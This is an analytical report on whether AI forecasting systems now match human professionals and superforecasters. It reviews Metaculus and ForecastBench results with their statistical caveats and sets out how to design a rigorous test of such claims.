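In spring, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions. If each team were equally likely to win each question, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. But the average scores were almost equal, because many of the bots' wins were larger.

A team can win most questions without being more accurate. Suppose the professionals give 5% to events that have a 10% chance, while the bots give 15%. The professionals win nine questions out of ten by 11 points each and lose the tenth by 110, so the bots come out ahead by an average of 1 point per question. The professionals' 64% shows that the close average depends partly on a few large wins by the bots. It doesn't show that the professionals are better forecasters, because a similar pattern could produce it.

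The professionals also look stronger individually than as a team. All ten outscored every bot in the second quarter of 2025, as did nine in spring 2026 and four in summer. Combining forecasts seems to help the bots. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

The individual ranking also uses total scores, so Preseen-Chestnut finished 15th in spring after answering only 71 of the 99 questions, although its average score would have placed it fifth. The nine professionals had read each other's forecasts, so their success isn't nine independent pieces of evidence.

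The bots' near parity in spring also depended on questions with numerical answers, such as the average US petrol price in April. They scored +3.5 on these, −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on multiple-choice questions. Without the numerical questions, their average would have been about −2.8. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups of questions.

Some of the bots' advantage on numerical questions may not come from forecasting skill. If the answer must be a whole number, a bot can submit a distribution with a spike at each whole number and almost nothing in between, which takes a lot of work for a human using the website. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

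The results for the top ten are weak evidence of how bots perform in general. In summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, about as far behind as the best ten had been in 2024.

It is also unclear what makes a bot good. Metaculus tested whether 33 bot features correlated with performance in spring, and no correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest, 0.42, was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast. In a separate comparison of eight pairs of Metaculus's own bots, the version that reasoned more won every time. The one-sided p-value is 0.004 if the pairs are independent, but they all answered the same questions.

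A newer model may no longer be enough for a bot to place near the top. In every tournament before spring 2026, at least one of Metaculus's own simple bots finished in the top ten, counting a version with a different research method in fall 2025. The best of them came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus attributes the drop to other developers improving the software around the models.

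### ForecastBench's questions

ForecastBench releases a new set of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, half of them dataset questions and half market questions. Bastani and colleagues give two examples from September 2025: a dataset question about whether Wikipedia would still list Summer McIntosh as the holder of a swimming world record a month later, and a market question about whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

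The overall score gives the two groups equal weight. The benchmark has one leaderboard for models without tools or market prices and another, the tournament leaderboard, where developers may use any method, including search and extra training.

Karger and colleagues wanted to make answering by hand impractical, so they gave developers the questions only 24 hours before the deadline and put 1,000 in each of the original sets. The software generated each set ten days before the deadline to leave time to survey human forecasters.

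The original rules also scored market questions that had not yet resolved, using the squared difference between the forecast and the latest crowd forecast. If the crowd stayed at 40%, a forecaster who also said 40% would score a perfect 0. Once the question resolved, the same forecast would score 0.24 on average, even if 40% was the true probability. Scores on unresolved questions therefore partly measured agreement with the crowd.

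### Comparing answers to different questions

The superforecasters and the current AI systems have answered different questions, so any comparison between them depends on ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment. For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. ForecastBench subtracts this from the forecaster's Brier score, then adds back the average difficulty. The table shows two invented examples in which the event happened and the average difficulty is 0.08.

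| Market price | Forecast | Brier score | Difficulty | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.64 | −0.07 |
| 95% | 93% | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.082 |

The first forecast has a much worse Brier score but a better adjusted score, because it did better than the market on a surprising outcome. The adjustment doesn't depend on the forecast, so honest forecasting remains the best strategy.

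Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. It assumes that each score is the sum of three parts:

score = forecaster's usual level + difficulty of the question + chance

This allows a comparison between forecasters who share no questions, as long as others link them. In this invented example, Model A links the superforecasters to Model B:

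| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | – |
| Model A | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Model B | – | 0.12 |

Model A scored 0.02 worse on the newer questions, so the method treats them as 0.02 harder. Model B's adjusted score is then 0.10, which is 0.02 worse than the superforecasters' score.

When two forecasters are compared through a linking model, the comparison includes the errors from both links. If each link, the difference between a forecaster and the linking model on shared questions, has a standard error of 0.007, the final gap has a standard error of about 0.010. ForecastBench has many linking models, which reduces this error.

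Using more models doesn't help if their forecasts all get worse for the same reason. Without access to news, a model relies on training data that become increasingly outdated. If outdated training data made Model A's score on the 2026 questions 0.01 worse, the questions themselves are only 0.01 harder, and Model B is 0.03 behind the superforecasters instead of 0.02.

Ageing models would therefore make newer AI systems look better relative to the superforecasters. The size of this effect on ForecastBench is unclear, but the prompts for dataset questions include a recent value of the quantity being forecast, which should reduce the effect.

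The market adjustment avoids the problem of ageing models but assumes that the market was equally accurate in both periods. If prices were less accurate in 2024 for reasons other than harder questions, it was easier for the superforecasters to beat them by a given margin then than it would be now.

### Why new systems wait 50 days

A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboards 50 days after it first submits forecasts. For example, GPT-5 entered the round of 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. Bastani and colleagues chose this period because their analysis showed that a reliable estimate requires about 50 days of forecasts.

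After 50 days, a new system's score on dataset questions covers only the two shortest horizons, 7 and 30 days. The difficulty adjustment can correct for short-term questions being easier, but not for a system being better at short-term than long-term forecasting.

A preliminary leaderboard shows results even sooner, once 225 dataset questions have resolved. This usually takes about ten days. In July 2026, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these early results robust, based on its own stability analysis. But a score after ten days covers only the one-week horizon, usually from a single round, so one unusual week in the stock market could affect many answers. Some submissions, including the top three, also came from the same developer.

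### From a clear gap to likely parity

In 2024, humans and models answered the same 200 questions, and Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001).

By October 2025, the best model was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues describe the comparison as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". On market questions, GPT-4.5 also mostly copied the prices in its prompts.

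The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* later reported scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.103 for the best AI systems, a gap of 0.017. The superforecasters' score had changed although their forecasts had not, so only the gap can be compared between the two dates.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had likely reached parity. It tested each leading system against the assumption that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters:

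| Developer | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two submissions | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of these differences is significant, but the institute did not report an equivalence test, and the four results are not independent. If the superforecasters were unlucky in July 2024, all four systems look better by comparison.

The human sample alone limits how small a gap the test could detect. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market, from 0.002 to 0.035 on 57 questions, implies a standard error of about 0.0084. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so this contributes about 0.0042 to its standard error. Even if everything else were known exactly, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.012. The real figure must be higher, because the AI systems' scores, the dataset questions and the difficulty adjustment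 also add error.

On market questions, Cassi's lead over the superforecasters in August was about 0.005 Brier points. This is less than 0.6 standard errors, even counting only the uncertainty in the superforecasters' score, so Cassi's higher rank is weak evidence that it had become better than them.

Bastani and colleagues had extended the models' improvement of 0.016 a year to predict parity in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The July result falls within this interval, but it is not a clean test of the prediction, because the trend came from models with simple prompts and no access to news. Cassi's system searches for current information and combines several models.

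### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, calls the human forecasts a frozen snapshot and disputes that the July result shows parity with superforecasters as they work in practice. The forecasts' age alone doesn't put the superforecasters at a disadvantage, because they used the news of July 2024 to forecast what would happen next. The greater problem is that the comparison depends on a chain of estimates that grows longer over time. The old forecasts also can't show whether superforecasters have improved since, for example by using AI for research.

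The objection that the superforecasters worked largely alone is stronger. Good Judgment cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research project behind the company, in which teams did better than individuals. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, which cancels some individual errors, but forecasters working alone can't correct each other's mistakes. A claim that a model matches this median is therefore weaker than a claim that it matches a team of superforecasters.

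Metaculus's professionals worked as a team, and the bots came close to them in spring and summer. So experts working alone is probably not the only reason that AI systems now look competitive with them. However, Metaculus combined ten bots, while ForecastBench scores each system separately.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts. But ForecastBench scores the AI systems on the forecasts they submit by the deadline, so they can't improve an answer later either. This limits what the benchmark measures but doesn't clearly favour either side.

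Good Judgment argues that many market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This weakens the institute's argument that market questions are a better test of judgment. Good Judgment would prefer questions from decision-makers, which often concern new situations with little data.

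In its own client work, Good Judgment has not found language models that match superforecasters, but it gives no scores and acknowledges that the sample is small. It also cited Metaculus's earlier tournaments, which the professionals won by a large margin. Wilson published the much closer spring result in September, so that evidence is now out of date.

Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the announcement. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the median member of the public. One respondent warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". This is a good reason to distrust a single winning entry, but a less convincing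 explanation for close results from three separate developers, although all three could benefit if the human forecasters were unlucky.

The institute shares some of these concerns. Its announcement lists these caveats:

- The extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.
- The results may change as more questions resolve.
- The confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the data fit parity better than an AI lead.

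The institute also promised a new round with superforecasters in fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions. This would let humans and current AI systems answer the same questions, as they did in 2024. If the wait is again 50 days, forecasts made in mid-October could not be scored before early December. Alexander's 19 November claim still relied on the 2024 forecasts. Good Judgment expects a new round to repeat the old problems unless the superforecasters can also work together and update their forecasts.

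### A place in the Metaculus Cup

Alexander's other evidence was the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concludes that humans and AI are statistically tied, because luck plays a large part in every forecasting contest. Luck makes the order of the top three uninformative, but it also means that those three places can't establish that humans and AI are equally good.

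Bots did even better in the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that they held five of the top ten places, including first. The leading bot had 661 points, two humans had 621 and 588, and two more bots had 557 and 533.

The 128-point gap between first and fifth place could easily be due to luck. If Cup scores vary from question to question about as much as the professionals' individual scores did in the spring tournament, a forecaster's total over 50 questions has a standard error of roughly 250 points. This estimate is rough because the Cup may score forecasts differently and the season wasn't over.

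Several bots near the top are better evidence than one, but they may use the same language models and get lucky with the same mistakes. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these placings to "exhibition results". The placings show that some bots can compete with strong individual forecasters, but not that bots match a team of professionals.

Results over several seasons are more informative. *AI Forecasting in 2026* tracks Metaculus's own bots across three Cups and compares them with participants who forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

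| Season | Rank among all participants | Rank among frequent participants |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bots finished in the top 7% overall each time, but in the lower half of frequent participants. They were simple, and the spring one used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the table is weak evidence of how well the best systems forecast.

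## Designing a test that could settle a claim

Suppose a developer says that an AI system forecasts as well as a team of professionals, and an evaluator wants a test whose result both sides would have to accept. The evaluator first picks the smallest difference the test must detect. A Brier difference of 0.01 is a sensible choice, because being ten percentage points off on every question worsens the score by that much on average.

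### One plan from start to finish

If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a true difference of 0.01 with 80% power takes 1,764 independent questions. If related questions multiply the variance by 2.5, the test needs 4,410 questions.

| True difference | Independent questions | With variance inflated 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 196 | 490 |
| 0.02 | 441 | 1,103 |
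| 0.01 | 1,764 | 4,410 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 | 17,640 |

Published results suggest that a standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic. The Polymarket study by Li and colleagues gives 95% intervals for five paired comparisons, which imply standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.21, with four of the five below 0.17. In an experiment by Bosse and colleagues, extra research improved one model's score by 0.009 on 500 questions and helped in 94.4% of bootstrap samples, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.13.

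All of these comparisons are between models, and a comparison with humans could vary more or less. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market implies a standard deviation of only about 0.06. The standard deviation depends mainly on how far apart the two forecasts usually are. As a rule of thumb, it is twice the typical gap times the square root of the Brier score that the midpoint of the two forecasts would get. With a gap of 20 percentage points and a score of 0.15, this gives 0.155. The evaluator can measure the gap in a small pilot and estimate how large the test must be before any question resolves.

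The developer in this example claims parity, so the evaluator needs an equivalence test. With a margin of 0.01 and two equally good forecasters, the test requires about 4,800 questions, after allowing for related questions. Showing only that the system is at most 0.01 worse than the professionals requires about 3,500.

For the basic plan of 4,410 questions, the evaluator could run six rounds of 735, two months apart. After the first round, the evaluator can use clustered standard errors to check whether the assumed inflation of 2.5 was about right. The evaluator may then change the number of questions, as long as the decision depends only on how much the differences vary and not on who is ahead.

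AI systems change a lot over a year-long test. If the developer freezes the system, the result may describe a product nobody uses any more, but if the developer keeps updating it, the result is an average over several systems. Either choice is defensible, but the developer has to make it before the first round.

Software can generate the 4,410 questions needed. Bosse and colleagues generated 14,073 candidate questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499, so three runs of that size would be enough. Resolving the 4,410 questions by hand at 13 minutes each would take about 955 hours. The evaluator can avoid most of that work by checking only the questions on which the two forecasts differ widely, because the others barely affect the paired difference.

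The main expense is the professionals' time. If ten of them spend ten minutes each on every question, they need 7,350 hours in total. Metaculus's recent tournaments have had about 100 shared questions a season, and at that rate the test would take 44 seasons. Panels of three would cut the hours by 70%, but a smaller panel would probably be easier for a model to beat.

### Getting more from each question

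One way to reduce the number of questions needed is to ask for numerical forecasts. For example, the evaluator can ask for a probability distribution over the price of petrol, rather than whether it will exceed $4, and score the whole distribution. Xu and colleagues list the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) as a standard scoring rule for such forecasts. CRPS applies the Brier score to every possible threshold. It takes the squared difference between the forecast probability that the value will be at or below each threshold and the outcome (1 if it is, 0 if not), then adds these up.

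Asking for numeric forecasts instead of yes/no forecasts can reduce the number of questions a test needs by roughly a third to a half. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, and one forecaster reports exactly that curve while another reports it shifted up by a quarter of a standard deviation. Scoring the full curves with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an evaluator needs about 530 independent questions to show who is better. If the questions ask only whether the value will exceed its median, the evaluator needs about 800. If they ask whether it will exceed a level it has a 10% chance of exceeding, the evaluator needs about 1,100.

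CRPS is in the units of the question, so the evaluator must rescale the scores, or a question about government debt in dollars will outweigh one about inflation. Many important questions have no natural numeric form, and using only numeric questions could change which forecaster wins. In the spring tournament, Metaculus's bots did better than the professionals on numeric questions but worse on the other types.

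Scoring forecasts against a later market price instead of the final outcome reduces the number of questions needed by much more. A price of 50% may move to 40% or 60% in a month, whereas the outcome will be 0% or 100%. The paired difference of two Brier scores is linear in the outcome, so using a later price leaves the average difference unchanged if prices are right on average. For example, if one forecaster gives a 50% event a probability of 50% and another gives it 60%, their scores differ by 0.01 on average. If the later price is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, using it keeps that average but lowers the standard deviation of the difference from 0.10 to 0.02, so the test needs 32 questions instead of 784.

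Scoring forecasts against later market prices introduces bias. If later prices for such events average 55% but the true chance is 50%, a forecaster who says 50% ties with one who says 60%. Adding questions makes the comparison more precise but does not remove the bias. The method also favours forecasters who predict what traders will believe, and it gives no credit for knowing something the market never learns before the question resolves. It is useful for tuning a system, especially on markets whose past prices were well calibrated, but it cannot support a claim to beat the market.

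If two forecasters' scores vary equally, asking both the same questions reduces the number of questions needed by the correlation between their scores. On the later questions in the Polymarket study, the squared errors of two Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a Claude and a Qwen model, so the reductions would be 75% and 53%. Adjusting for known difficulty helps most when forecasters must answer different questions. Subtracting the market's score on each question, as ForecastBench does, then achieves part of the same reduction.

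Once both sides answer the same questions, further adjustment adds little precision. Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor Opus 4.1 were only 0.009 apart overall, but on 34 geopolitics questions Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 and Opus 4.1 scored 0.102. Removing all such differences between topics would still reduce the variance of their paired differences by only about 2%.

### Looking at the scores before the end

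Most evaluators will look at the scores before a year has passed. But a 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true difference when they look only once, at a planned time. If they look after every question and stop when the interval excludes zero, they have many more chances to mistake chance for a real difference.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, solve this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each question, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average difference up to that point. In a simulation with 10,000 rounds, their main versions of the sequence never missed the true difference. The chance that an ordinary interval had missed it at least once rose far above 5% and kept growing.

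In the simplest version, the interval after t questions extends on either side of the observed difference by

σ × √((t + ρ) × ln((t + ρ)/(α²ρ))) / t

Here σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, α is 0.05 and ρ is a number the evaluator fixes in advance. The interval is narrowest, relative to an ordinary fixed-sample interval, when t is about eight times ρ. The formula is only approximate when σ is estimated. Choe and Ramdas prefer a version that adapts to the observed variance, but it needs a computer. The table uses σ = 0.15 and ρ = 410.

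| Independent questions so far | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±0.013 | ±0.024 |
| 1,000 | ±0.009 | ±0.015 |
| 2,000 | ±0.007 | ±0.010 |
| 3,400 | ±0.005 | ±0.008 |

Suppose the AI system leads by 0.015 after 500 questions. The ordinary interval excludes zero, but the confidence sequence still includes it. If the lead stays at 0.015, the confidence sequence will exclude zero shortly after question 1,000, and the developer can then announce a win regardless of how often anyone checked the results.

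This freedom can require many more questions if the true difference is small. To have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.01, the evaluator must be ready to ask about 3,400 independent questions instead of 1,764. But if the true difference is 0.02, the test will typically end after about 640 questions.

Choe and Ramdas also give an equivalent measure of evidence, which works like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that one forecaster is no better than the other. If that claim is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. Running one test in each direction keeps the overall false positive rate within the usual 5%.

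They applied both methods to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing probabilities from the statistics site FiveThirtyEight with those implied by betting odds. The odds were better by 0.0006 to 0.0027 Brier points, and the winnings reached $2,979. The interval settled on one side of zero after about 10,000 games. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends these methods to more than two forecasters and to scores such as CRPS.

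The basic method assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast is made, as in baseball. Forecasting tournaments break this assumption because their questions overlap in time, and Choe and Ramdas say that forecasts made several rounds ahead need more conservative methods. Related questions are another problem. The evaluator can reduce it by treating each group of related questions, or each whole round, as a single observation.

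Scoring forecasts before all the questions have closed also favours whoever gives higher probabilities, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only as Yes. The evaluator should therefore wait until each question's planned closing date to count it, even if it resolves sooner.

### Consistency checks

Some forecasting errors can be detected before any outcomes are known. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One of their measures of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The two forecasts above would guarantee a profit of about 0.01, which the paper uses as the threshold for failing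 a check.

They ran the checks on forecasters built from eight language models, then compared the results with Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. The table shows the correlations. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
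| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations for single checks (ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions), so it probably overstates how well that check would predict accuracy elsewhere. There were also few forecasters. With 12 independent forecasters, for example, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.88. Paleka and colleagues caution that their selection was limited and that better models may simply be better at both tasks. For comparison, error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores.

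The stronger evidence against relying on consistency checks comes from an attempt to improve a forecaster. Adjusting GPT-4o mini's answers to make them more consistent worked on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy. A program that always answers 50% passes the negation check and several others without using any information about the questions.

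Even a failed check proves only a small loss of accuracy. Changing the 50% and 60% to 45% and 55% improves the average Brier score by just 0.0025, whoever wins. These checks can reveal a system's inconsistent forecasts before anyone spends a year testing it, but they cannot show that it forecasts well. They are most attractive for distant events, and developers can already use the 3,000 checks that Paleka and colleagues have published on questions that resolve by 2028.

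### What to report, and what it costs

Readers can judge a claim if the evaluator reports five things. The first four also limit what the evaluator can do after seeing the results.

| Item | Main cost | Claim that remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration in advance | Freedom to change the system or the analysis | A promising result that needs a new test |
| Separate time periods | About a year | The system did well in this period |
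| Cutoff and search controls | Little in a live test, a lot in a backtest | At most, one model beat a similar one with the same access |
| Whether prices were visible | A second run without prices | The whole system, including any copying, was accurate |
| Margin for parity | Thousands of questions | No difference found, with the smallest one the test could detect |

Registration should cover the version of the system, how many variants the developer tried, the main score, and the rules for choosing questions and for stopping. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's method, each system publishes a scrambled code of its forecasts on a blockchain before the deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards, so nobody can copy or alter them. A developer could still register twenty systems and advertise only the best one.

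In a backtest, each period also needs its own as-of date. In their paper on pitfalls, Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. The evaluator should still name one as the main score, because otherwise the developer can choose whichever is most flattering.

A live test controls outcome leakage with almost no extra work. A backtest needs questions from after the model's release, plus a frozen archive or a search filter with a human audit. A full record of a run, such as the one Ma and colleagues provide, includes the questions, the model and its cutoff, the gap between the as-of date and the resolution, the limits on steps and searches, the prompts, and the rules for reading and scoring answers. They also record a fingerprint of the leak filter's prompt so others can check that nobody changed it. Such records are rare. Xu and colleagues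 cite an audit in which none of the eight papers on agents reported what the agents cost to run.

If the system could see prices, the evaluator should report how much more accurate its forecasts were than those prices. A claim about the system's own judgment also needs a second run, with prices removed from both the prompt and the search results.

The standard error should include the randomness in the system's answers and the correlation between questions. The bootstrap in *AIA Forecaster* leaves out the randomness in answers. When Kotawala allowed for correlation between MMLU-Pro questions on the same subject, the benchmark could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, up from four.

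An evaluator who can't carry out the full plan can still make a useful claim. For example, they could use a single live round to test whether the system is worse than the professionals by more than 0.02. With the same assumptions about variance, that takes about 870 questions.
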